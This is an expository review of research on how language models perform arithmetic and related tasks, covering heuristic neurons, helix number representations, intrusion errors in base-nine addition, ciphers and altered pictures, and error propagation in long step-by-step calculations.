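Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems a rule covers and an equal number of problems on which a neuron was most active or helpful. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 key neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The standard is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers about half of all problems, so a neuron with random preferences would overlap with it by about 50%.

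Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that covered the same problem did far more damage than switching off equally many from rules that did not cover it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

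### Why some problems fail

Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible reasons Llama-3-8B gets some problems wrong. Too few heuristics might cover a problem, or the ones that cover it might give the right answer too little support. For example, a neuron that responds to most problems whose first number is even might not respond when that number is 226.

They compared 50 problems the model had solved with 50 it had got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, they added up how much these neurons raised the score of the right answer, given how active each one was. The total was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong.

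This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the difference was small and the model's answer also depends on how much support the wrong answers get. The model answers correctly if 158 gets 10 points and 168 gets 9, but wrongly if 158 gets 12 and 168 gets 13, even though the right answer has more support in the second case. A better test would compare the support for the right answer with that for the wrong answer the model gave. That comparison could also help explain why the model wrote 168 and not, say, 157.

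### The wrong answers that voting favours

Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68 and each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Answer | 150 to 180 | 140 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 168 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 153 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 156 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
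| 157 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |

The most likely errors are answers that break only one rule. Some of these, such as 168, have the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. Others, such as 153, are about the right size but have a wrong remainder. 157 is closer to the correct answer than any of them, but it scores lower because changing a number by 1 changes both whether it is even and its remainder after division by 5. If the rule for 140 to 160 responds weakly to this problem, 168 will score almost as high as 158, and a slight bias elsewhere in the network could decide between them.

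An ensemble's errors are therefore structured and can match those of a procedural bug. A child who borrows for the ones column but forgets to reduce the tens digit also answers 168. A problem without borrowing, such as 286 − 124 = 162, would distinguish the two explanations, because the child would get it right but an ensemble could still answer 152 or 172.

An ensemble could produce errors at close carries without computing any carries. In 144 + 254 = 398, the tens column sums to 9, and the answer is just below 400. Rules for the ranges 300 to 399 and 400 to 499 would be least reliable near 400, so the model might well start its answer with a 4. In general, the carry potential for the hundreds column is close to a whole number exactly when the sum is close to a multiple of 100, so errors there could come from misjudging either a carry or the size of the whole sum.

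### Sums that are wrong by exactly ten

The two parallel paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a simple combination of heuristics. For 36 + 59, one path gives an estimate of about 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5. If the model then chose the number ending in 5 closest to its estimate, it would answer correctly for any estimate between 90 and 100. Any error would be a multiple of 10, such as answering 85 from an estimate of 89 or 105 from an estimate of 101.

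Forgotten carries would also make answers 10 too low, but a large set of errors can distinguish the two explanations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave GPT-J all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 80.5% right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high, and forgotten carries would not explain the second group.

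If forgotten carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, the ones digits in all those sums should add up to at least 10, which is true of only 45% of sums in general. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among other errors. More than 400 answers were 10 too low, enough to reveal such a large difference, so forgotten carries cannot explain most of these errors.

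The scores GPT-J gave to possible answers suggest another explanation. They rose and fell in a cycle of 10, so if the right answer was 95, then 85 and 105 also scored highly. They also tended to be lower for larger numbers, which may be why the model more often answered 10 too low than 10 too high.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark trace this cycle to how the model represents numbers. They found that they could describe GPT-J's internal state for a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles. The position on a circle with period *T* is

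(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same position, so this circle records the last digit. The line and circles together form a generalized helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that a model represents numbers as points on a helix and adds two numbers by combining their positions to get the position of the sum, much like moving the hand of a clock. In the paper's tests, replacing the model's state for a number with the fitted helix preserved most of the information the model needed for addition. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

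This code explains why errors of 10 would be common. The table shows how far an error moves the answer around each circle.

| Size of the error | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 18° |
| 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |

An error of 10 doesn't change the answer's position on the three smaller circles. Only the largest circle and the line distinguish 85 from 95, so a small inaccuracy in both could produce the wrong answer. An error of 1 barely moves the answer on the largest circle but puts it on the opposite side of the smallest.

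The smaller circles also make up for the imprecision of the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and tried to add using only positions on that line. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

### Products that keep the right parity

A model can also get one property of a product right while getting another wrong. *Close enough?* tested small models on 16,991 products. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in 3,542 of them, but 92.7% of those wrong digits had the correct parity (odd or even). Four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so a wrong digit chosen at random would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time. This baseline hardly changes after adjusting for how often the model writes each digit.

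The pattern held on both easy and difficult problems. It held for 94% of wrong tens digits when neither number had more than two digits, and for 91% of wrong hundreds digits when both numbers had three digits, where the model got only 26.5% of products right.

An ordinary carrying fault cannot explain the pattern. A carry that is one too high or one too low always changes the next digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of the wrong tens digits can be errors of this kind. Forgetting the carry from the ones column would preserve parity only when the carry was even. Of the 81 products in the 1-to-9 multiplication table, 58 produce a carry, and 26 of those carries (45%) are even, which is about the same as chance.

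The noisy quantization model had described small models' addition errors well, and *Close enough?* also tried it on Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers. Its best fit had an R² of −1.74, worse than predicting the same error rate for every digit. This rules out that formula but not every account based on carrying, because long multiplication creates several partial products and much larger carries than the addition problems did.

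A heuristic for remainders after division by 4 could produce the parity pattern, because an answer with the right last digit and the right remainder must also have a tens digit of the right parity. For example, 37 × 48 = 1,776, which is divisible by 4, and every multiple of 4 that ends in 6 has an odd tens digit. An investigator could check whether Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products usually have the right remainder, and then look for neurons that respond to it.

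The errors are different in the leading digits. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, and few had the right parity. *Close enough?* suggests that errors in carrying build up there. A slightly wrong estimate of the product's size could also change a leading digit by one. The model's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%, which fits a good estimate of the size. But column-by-column multiplication with mistakes in the lower columns would also give answers close to the right size.

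The parity pattern was weaker or absent in other models. When two other small Qwen models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 69.5% and 67.9% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which got far fewer products right, did no better than chance. But accuracy cannot explain the difference between the two Qwen3.5 models, because the smaller one got more products right (60.8% against 56.4%) and preserved parity much less often. So far, the strong effect has appeared in only one small model, so it doesn't show how language models multiply in general.

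### When two cues disagree

Comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m is a cleaner test of heuristics, because the exact method is easy to specify. It converts both quantities to the same unit and then compares them. A model could instead combine two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the cues conflict, since 110 is more than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

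In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on comparisons of lengths and masses. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger than the other and fell sharply when the two were close. This pattern alone does not show whether the models used heuristics or converted the units, because a model that converted imprecisely would also struggle with close comparisons.

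The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences between metric lengths each predictor explained (R²). In the close comparisons, the larger length was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both lengths converted to a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
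| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit has the smaller number, so the cues always conflict. The high score of 0.763 means that the model consistently favored one kind of answer. For example, a model that favored the larger unit would be right that 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm but would wrongly answer that it is also longer than 130 cm. Imprecise conversion alone would not produce this bias.

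The low score for conversion is less informative, because the difference between the lengths hardly varies in close comparisons. Some quantities might also be easier for the model to write than others, regardless of their length. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Sasaki and colleagues shifted the models' answers more effectively by intervening on the internal states associated with the two cues than on those associated with the converted quantities.

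### One general algorithm at a finer grain

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics may instead be parts of a single general algorithm. For example, a neuron that responds when a sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 covers only a fifth of all sums, but neurons for the other four remainders cover the rest.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B this way. The network represents numbers as positions on several circles and solves a smaller addition problem on each one. For 6 + 8, the sum leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 2, and of 4 after division by 5 or by 10. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the largest circle picks out 14. Positions on the largest circle are imprecise, so the smaller circles help separate nearby numbers.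 For example, 17 is odd, which distinguishes it from 16 and 18. The procedure works for any two numbers in its range, even though each neuron handles only one part of it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in one layer that fall into groups for the different circles. The model uses the same neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Heuristics learned separately for each task would be unlikely to transfer so well.

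The same experiment shows how easily an investigator can blame errors on the wrong step. Llama got 82% of the month questions right when the interval was at most 12 months, and most of its errors were on questions that ran past December. For questions it answered wrongly, copying its state into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model made its mistake later, when it converted the sum to a month. From the errors alone, an investigator might have concluded that it could not add beyond 12.

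The copied state also raised the probability of 114, occasionally above that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in these tasks, because the tasks never require one. The answer 114 has the right remainder on every circle but the wrong size, as expected of an error produced by voting. A general algorithm that computes each remainder separately can therefore make the same errors as an ensemble.

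*Modular Arithmetic* proposes a different general structure, with separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B the problem 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of its ones-digit neurons with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer changed from 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, this kind of replacement changed the answer in the intended way 51% of the time. They also found that neurons for even results belonged to the ones-digit group, and neurons for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds-digit group. They suggest that such heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit addition, though they describe this part of their study as small and preliminary.

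None of these accounts is complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify how GPT-J combines two helices into a third, and their description fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well, so they think Llama may also use other methods. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons did not respond to all the problems their rule should cover. This would be a flaw in a general algorithm, but it is unsurprising in a loose collection of heuristics.

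That last finding suggests that errors could distinguish the two accounts. If a general algorithm fails because its largest circle is imprecise, its accuracy should depend mainly on the size of the answer, so all sums that come to 95 should be about equally difficult. If the model instead relies on patchy heuristics, errors should cluster around particular numbers. For instance, a model whose neuron for even numbers does not respond to 226 should do worse on many subtractions that start with 226 than on similar ones that start with 224 or 228.

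## When familiar answers intrude in changed tasks

A model that adds decimal numbers well, whether it uses heuristics or a general algorithm, may have learned a method that works only in decimal. Investigators can test this by changing one rule of a familiar task and choosing problems where the old rule gives a different answer. An *intrusion error* is a wrong answer that would be right in the familiar version of the task. Investigators can work out these answers in advance, so the errors are easy to recognise.

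Addition in base nine is a good example. The digits run from 0 to 8, and the columns count ones, nines and eighty-ones, so 27 means two nines and seven ones (25 in decimal). To add 27 and 62, start with 7 + 2, which makes exactly nine, so write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which again makes nine, so the answer is 100. Different faults lead to different wrong answers:

| Answer to 27 + 62 | How a model could reach it |
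|---|---|
| 100 | Correct base-nine addition |
| 89 | Plain decimal addition |
| 81 | Converting to decimal (25 + 56) and not converting back |
| 80 | Base-nine addition with the carry from the ones column lost |
| 90 | Base-nine addition in the ones column, decimal in the next |

Only 89, the base-ten answer, is a full intrusion error. A model that answers 81 has understood the changed rule and found the right quantity, but written it in base ten. The problem 27 + 61 would not reveal whether a model ignored the base, because no column reaches nine and the answer is 88 in both bases.

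### Base nine and the comprehension check

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) developed this design for language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed one rule in each of 11 tasks. In one, the model had to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In others, it had to find chords on a retuned guitar or draw a house upside down. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and an early version of Claude.

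The arithmetic test used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and left out any sum whose answer would be the same in decimal. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

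The column method is the same in every base, so a model that used one general method should do about equally well in bases 8 and 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to familiarity, since bases 8 and 16 are more common than 9 and 11.

The comprehension check tests whether a model has understood the instruction about the base by asking for the next number after a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base nine. But half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 0, and the next number after those ends in 1 in any base, so a model that ignored the base completely would score about 50%. Claude scored 47.5% on the base-nine check and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so their low scores on the sums (0.2% and 2.2%) may show only that they had not understood the instruction. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it got at least 80 of the 100 questions where the base matters right, and misreading the base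 is unlikely to explain most of its errors on the sums.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy on these sums, but not how many of the wrong answers were the decimal sum. Since every decimal answer counted as an error, GPT-4 gave the decimal sum on at most 76.6% of base-nine problems when it answered directly and at most 61.4% when it worked step by step, though the true rates could be much lower.

Their chess task shows why the difference matters. The models had to judge whether an opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Each of the 400 openings was legal under one arrangement and illegal under the other, so any wrong judgement in the changed task was the right one for ordinary chess. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 87.8% right with the normal arrangement and 53.6% with the changed one. Its intrusion rate was therefore at most 46.4%, below the 50% expected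 from random guessing. Although accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, the results don't show that GPT-4 mostly followed the familiar rule. It may have been guessing, or it may have followed the old arrangement on some openings and the new one on others.

### Measuring an intrusion rate

An *intrusion rate* is the share of all answers that match the familiar one. The share of wrong answers that match it shows how much of the error the habit could explain. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 sums right and gives the decimal answer to another 480, its intrusion rate is 48%, and intrusions make up 80% of its errors.

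Any measure of how often a model gives the familiar answer needs a chance baseline, because a model can reach that answer by accident. When a two-digit sum in base nine involves a carry, the correct answer, read as an ordinary number, is 1, 10 or 11 more than the decimal answer. A carry out of the ones column adds 1 to the difference, and a carry out of the next column adds 10. In 18 + 25 = 44, the decimal answer is 43, which a model could also reach through a small arithmetic error. The sum 27 + 62 is a better test, because its correct answer, 100, differs from the decimal answer, 89, by 11.

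One way to estimate the baseline of accidental matches is to count errors of the same size in the opposite direction. Suppose a model attempts 200 base-nine sums like 18 + 25. It gives the decimal answer, which is one too low, 70 times, and an answer one too high 10 times. If slips go both ways equally often, about 10 of the 70 are slips and the other 60, or 30% of all answers, are intrusions. Slips may not be symmetrical, though, since a lost carry always makes an answer too low. Accidental matches are less likely in base eight, because the decimal and correct answers differ by 2, 20 or 22.

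### Errors that drift towards probable text

The familiar answer that intrudes can also be a probable word or sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model leans towards probable text whenever it is unsure of the answer, because it is trained mainly to predict the next word. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple tasks such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

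In a more precise test, they changed one word in each sentence to a similar but unlikely one, then enciphered the sentence. One correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 ended it with "own". Both models gave the familiar word more often than the correct one. This must rarely happen by chance, because an accidental wrong letter would seldom produce the one word that suits the sentence.

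GPT-4 made different errors with a shift of 10 places, which is much rarer in internet text. Given one sentence about a doctor of humanities, it produced the opening of Hamlet's best-known soliloquy. Its answers were an average of 68.4 single-letter changes away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for the 13-place shift. With the 13-place shift, the model decoded nearly everything and then favoured a probable word. With the 10-place shift, it seems to have decoded very little and filled the gap with something well known. Only the 13-place errors suggest that a habit interfered with a working procedure, although both kinds produce familiar text.

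A model can also fail a rare version of a task without giving the familiar answer. GPT-4 got 33% of problems right when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. For an input of 328 in the second task, GPT-4 answered 457.6, which is neither the correct answer, 490.2, nor the result of the Fahrenheit formula, 622.4.

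OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on many of these tests. But *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that it was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

### Other bases and other symbols

More recent reasoning models can add in unfamiliar bases, though the smaller ones do it unreliably. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI on numbers of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once. In base-seven multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems.

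The smallest DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit additions in base seven right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. If it had an 8% chance of success on every attempt at every sum, it would solve about 93% of them within 32 attempts, so its failures do not seem tied to particular sums. Lucky guesses could not explain these results because such sums have hundreds of possible answers, so the model could evidently add in base seven, though it usually failed to do so.

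These success rates do not show which wrong answers the models gave. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses Wu and colleagues' prompt, prints a few responses to 66 + 50 in base seven. One ends with 116, the decimal sum, and others reach the correct answer, 146. These examples confirm that models still sometimes give the decimal sum, but there are too few to estimate how often.

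*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still add when the digits were replaced with other symbols, and whether they gave the same answer to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*. Accuracy with symbols was at most 7.5%, and the models gave different answers to the two orders in up to 20% of cases. Telling the models the rules of addition made them less accurate. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rules.

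The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. An arbitrary set of symbols has no familiar wrong answer, so the test cannot reveal an intrusion. The model could also fail when translating the symbols into digits or the answer back into symbols. Asking it only to translate would show how often translation fails. When the same two numbers are added in both orders, a model that adds correctly except for random slips on 10% of sums would get exactly one order right 18% of the time.

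De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, keep the task as simple addition but use symbols with misleading meanings, and vary how distracting those meanings are. If the symbols are equally hard to translate at every level of distraction, any extra errors at the higher levels should come from the misleading meanings.

### Altered puzzles

A small change to the wording of a well-known puzzle can make its usual solution wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on familiar logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much less accurate on the altered versions. Most of the errors were recalled solutions or over-elaborate reasoning. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered versions.

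*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found similar errors in models trained to reason, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3. In one case, the prompt stated outright that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model read this statement correctly but treated it as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

A model's answer to a puzzle doesn't always show whether the model relied on the familiar solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares people and models on riddles with a trick and on altered versions in which the trick no longer applies. It records the strategy behind each answer separately from whether the answer is right, so it can distinguish a model that looks for a trick in a plain question from one that takes the question literally and makes a mistake.

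Models do not always favour a familiar solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. If the models remembered the original, they should have favoured it. Because they could also reach it without remembering it, the researchers first forecast how often that would happen from the search procedures the models seemed to use. Three models gave the original solution only 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points more often than forecast, with margins of error of about five points. A strong preference is therefore unlikely, though nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training.

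### Altered pictures

The clearest intrusion rates come from tests with altered pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added, for example, a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard, and asked five models that accept images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or rows. Their "bias rate", the share of answers that match the familiar version, is an intrusion rate.

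| Pictures | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| Altered, with the background removed | 38.1% | 35.1% |

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. About nine in ten of their wrong answers on the altered pictures were the familiar number. Telling the models to rely only on the image, or showing them other examples of altered pictures, helped very little. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, made similar errors.

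Models could often give the familiar answer by chance, because most of the alterations add or remove a single item. A model that miscounts five legs by one will answer four or six, and four is also the familiar answer. Adding two legs would make the test stricter. But miscounting alone would not explain why removing the background more than halved the intrusion rate, since the legs were still there to count.

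Removing the background also revealed that the models were poor at counting even when the habit was weaker, which the high intrusion rate had partly hidden. Familiar answers fell by 41 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 21, so about half of the lost familiar answers were replaced by other wrong ones.

Vo and colleagues also made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models had never seen these grids, yet 56% of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A "familiar" answer can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

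### Does an intrusion mean that the procedure is missing?

A model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base nine may have no general method of addition. But it may also have one that loses to a stronger habit, much as some heuristics outvote others. Or it may have misread the instruction, or found the changed task harder for some unrelated reason. Each explanation suggests a different control:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
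|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Ask a simpler question that depends on the same instruction | The model fails that too |
| Harder task | Compare changed versions that are equally hard but not equally familiar | The model does equally badly on both |
| Habit defeats a working procedure | Keep the changed rule but weaken the familiar cue | Accuracy rises sharply |
| No working procedure | Weaken the familiar cue in the same way | Familiar answers give way to other wrong ones |

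*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested models on an optical illusion that makes one of two shapes look larger. The prompt falsely stated that the other shape was slightly larger, then asked which one looked larger "even so". Most answers still followed the illusion. On control images, where the researchers randomly chose which side to call larger, Claude Sonnet named that side 84% of the time, so the illusion had overridden a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow. Claude Haiku, answering without extended reasoning, chose the opposite side on 69% of the control images, apparently because it took "even so" to signal a contrast. Some of its illusion answers may therefore have come from the wording.

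Difficulty is a serious rival explanation for errors on some changed tasks. For instance, a model naming a note from a melody in a new key might first find the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Base-nine answers also have slightly more digits on average than base-ten answers. But difficulty cannot easily explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base eight than in base nine. McCoy and colleagues found an even sharper contrast with ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences shifted by one letter and 76% of those shifted by three, but only 2% of those shifted by two, even though a general shifting procedure would work for all three.

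There is good evidence that GPT-4 could carry out more of the procedure for base-nine addition than its errors suggested. When Wu and colleagues put worked examples of other base-nine sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen. The examples could not have supplied the answers to 1,000 different sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to apply the method they showed. But it may have learned that method from the examples, rather than having already learned it and defaulted to base ten without them. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the examples with a few lines of counting in base nine, which would indicate the changed rule without showing how to add.

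The evidence from pictures is more mixed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple probe on the output of the model's image-processing part, and it identified the number of legs correctly 95% of the time. The information needed to answer correctly was there, and the researchers suggest that the language part of the model overrode it. But the language part may never have learned to use that information. The models also counted poorly without a background, which suggests that this was part of the problem.

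People make such errors too. Vo and colleagues report that people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the altered pictures. That is far better than the models, and even a person who miscounts the stripes on a logo at a glance knows how to count them. Wu and colleagues likewise expect people to do worse in base nine when rushed, but to succeed with time to reason and revise. A fair comparison would therefore test people and models both quickly and with time to check their work.

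Sums that have the same answer in decimal and base nine are another useful control, although Wu and colleagues left them out. A model that always adds in decimal will get 27 + 61 = 88 right and answer 27 + 62 with 89. A model that tries to use base nine but drops carries will also get the first sum right, but will answer the second with 80. If a model often gets even the first sum wrong, the unfamiliar instruction has disrupted its addition more generally, and an occasional 89 is little evidence that it defaults to decimal.

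## Errors in long step-by-step reasoning

When a model writes out its working, an investigator can check every line as well as the final answer, and find where the calculation first went wrong. Some later lines contain new mistakes, while others correctly process a number that was already wrong.

Suppose a model multiplies 49 by 7 and starts by writing 7 × 9 = 56 instead of 63. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines three kinds of error, which the table illustrates with this example. The last two rows show alternative ways the model could continue.

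| Step | Correct | Model writes | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ones | 7 × 9 = 63 | 7 × 9 = 56 | Local error: right inputs, wrong result |
| Add the carry | 28 + 6 = 34 | 28 + 5 = 33 | Propagation error: right calculation on a wrong input |
| Add the carry | 28 + 6 = 34 | 28 + 5 = 34 | Restoration error: right value from a wrong calculation |

These definitions do not cover a line such as 28 + 5 = 35, which starts from a wrong carry and adds a new mistake. An investigator can find such lines by checking each line against the model's earlier numbers.

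### When the steps do not produce the answer

Written steps reveal a model's procedure only if the model used them to reach its answer. When Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one faulty step. They suggest the models may have memorised some products from their training text. If so, the written steps contributed little to those answers.

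*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example. Mistral-7B was given a short calculation starting from 8 and 7. It first answered 12, then worked through every step correctly and reached 8, but repeated that the final result was 12.

A model can also reach a correct answer after a faulty step simply because the step didn't affect the answer or because the model later corrected it. In seven of the ten models whose steps Panda and colleagues checked most closely, 12% to 20% of all attempts combined a right answer with a wrong step. But some of their procedures include steps that don't affect the answer, and they recorded the first value a model wrote for each step, so mistakes that were later corrected still counted.

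Solutions can also have a wrong final answer without any identifiable faulty step, as Zhang and Graf (2025) found in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*.

### Familiar fragments or composed steps

Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph, with arrows leading to each intermediate result from the numbers used to compute it. They did this for multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. The models of the time did poorly on the larger problems. GPT-4, for example, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

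"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) concluded that models match fragments of calculations seen in training and do not learn to combine steps into a general procedure. Its best evidence comes from training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps. Occasional slips in a correct procedure would have lowered accuracy more gradually as the problems grew. The result suggests an incomplete procedure, like that of a child who has practised only two-column subtraction and learned to borrow from the leftmost column, which gives wrong answers when there are more columns.

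When the model's final answer was right, the chains of steps leading to its intermediate results had appeared in the training data more often than when the answer was wrong. This fits the idea that the model matches fragments of its training data, but a model with a general procedure might also make fewer errors on the calculations it had seen most often in training.

Propagation errors also usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues took this to mean that models can perform single steps but cannot combine them. However, one local error can make many later numbers wrong even if the model makes no other mistakes. In the example above, writing 56 leads to a wrong carry, a wrong sum and a wrong answer. Occasional mistakes in a correct procedure would therefore produce the same imbalance.

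Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that long calculations must fail. In the simplest case, they assume that each step fails independently, as in the formula for close carries, and that the model never recovers. If each step had a 1% chance of failing, the model would complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. This calculation is about slips, so it applies equally to a model that has learned the whole procedure.

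Later models overcame many of these failures. In Zhang and Graf's test, OpenAI's o1 correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in all 30 attempts, while GPT-4o did so in 2.

### The claim of a reasoning collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a related claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* about models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

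Shojaee and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had many tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

Accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden change in how the model works. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical model that always follows the right procedure but gets one move in 1,000 wrong.

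| Disks | Moves | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant rate of slips per step would look like a collapse in accuracy when plotted against the number of disks. Supplying the algorithm would not help, because the model's procedure is already correct. But a constant slip rate does not explain why the model wrote less as the puzzles grew.

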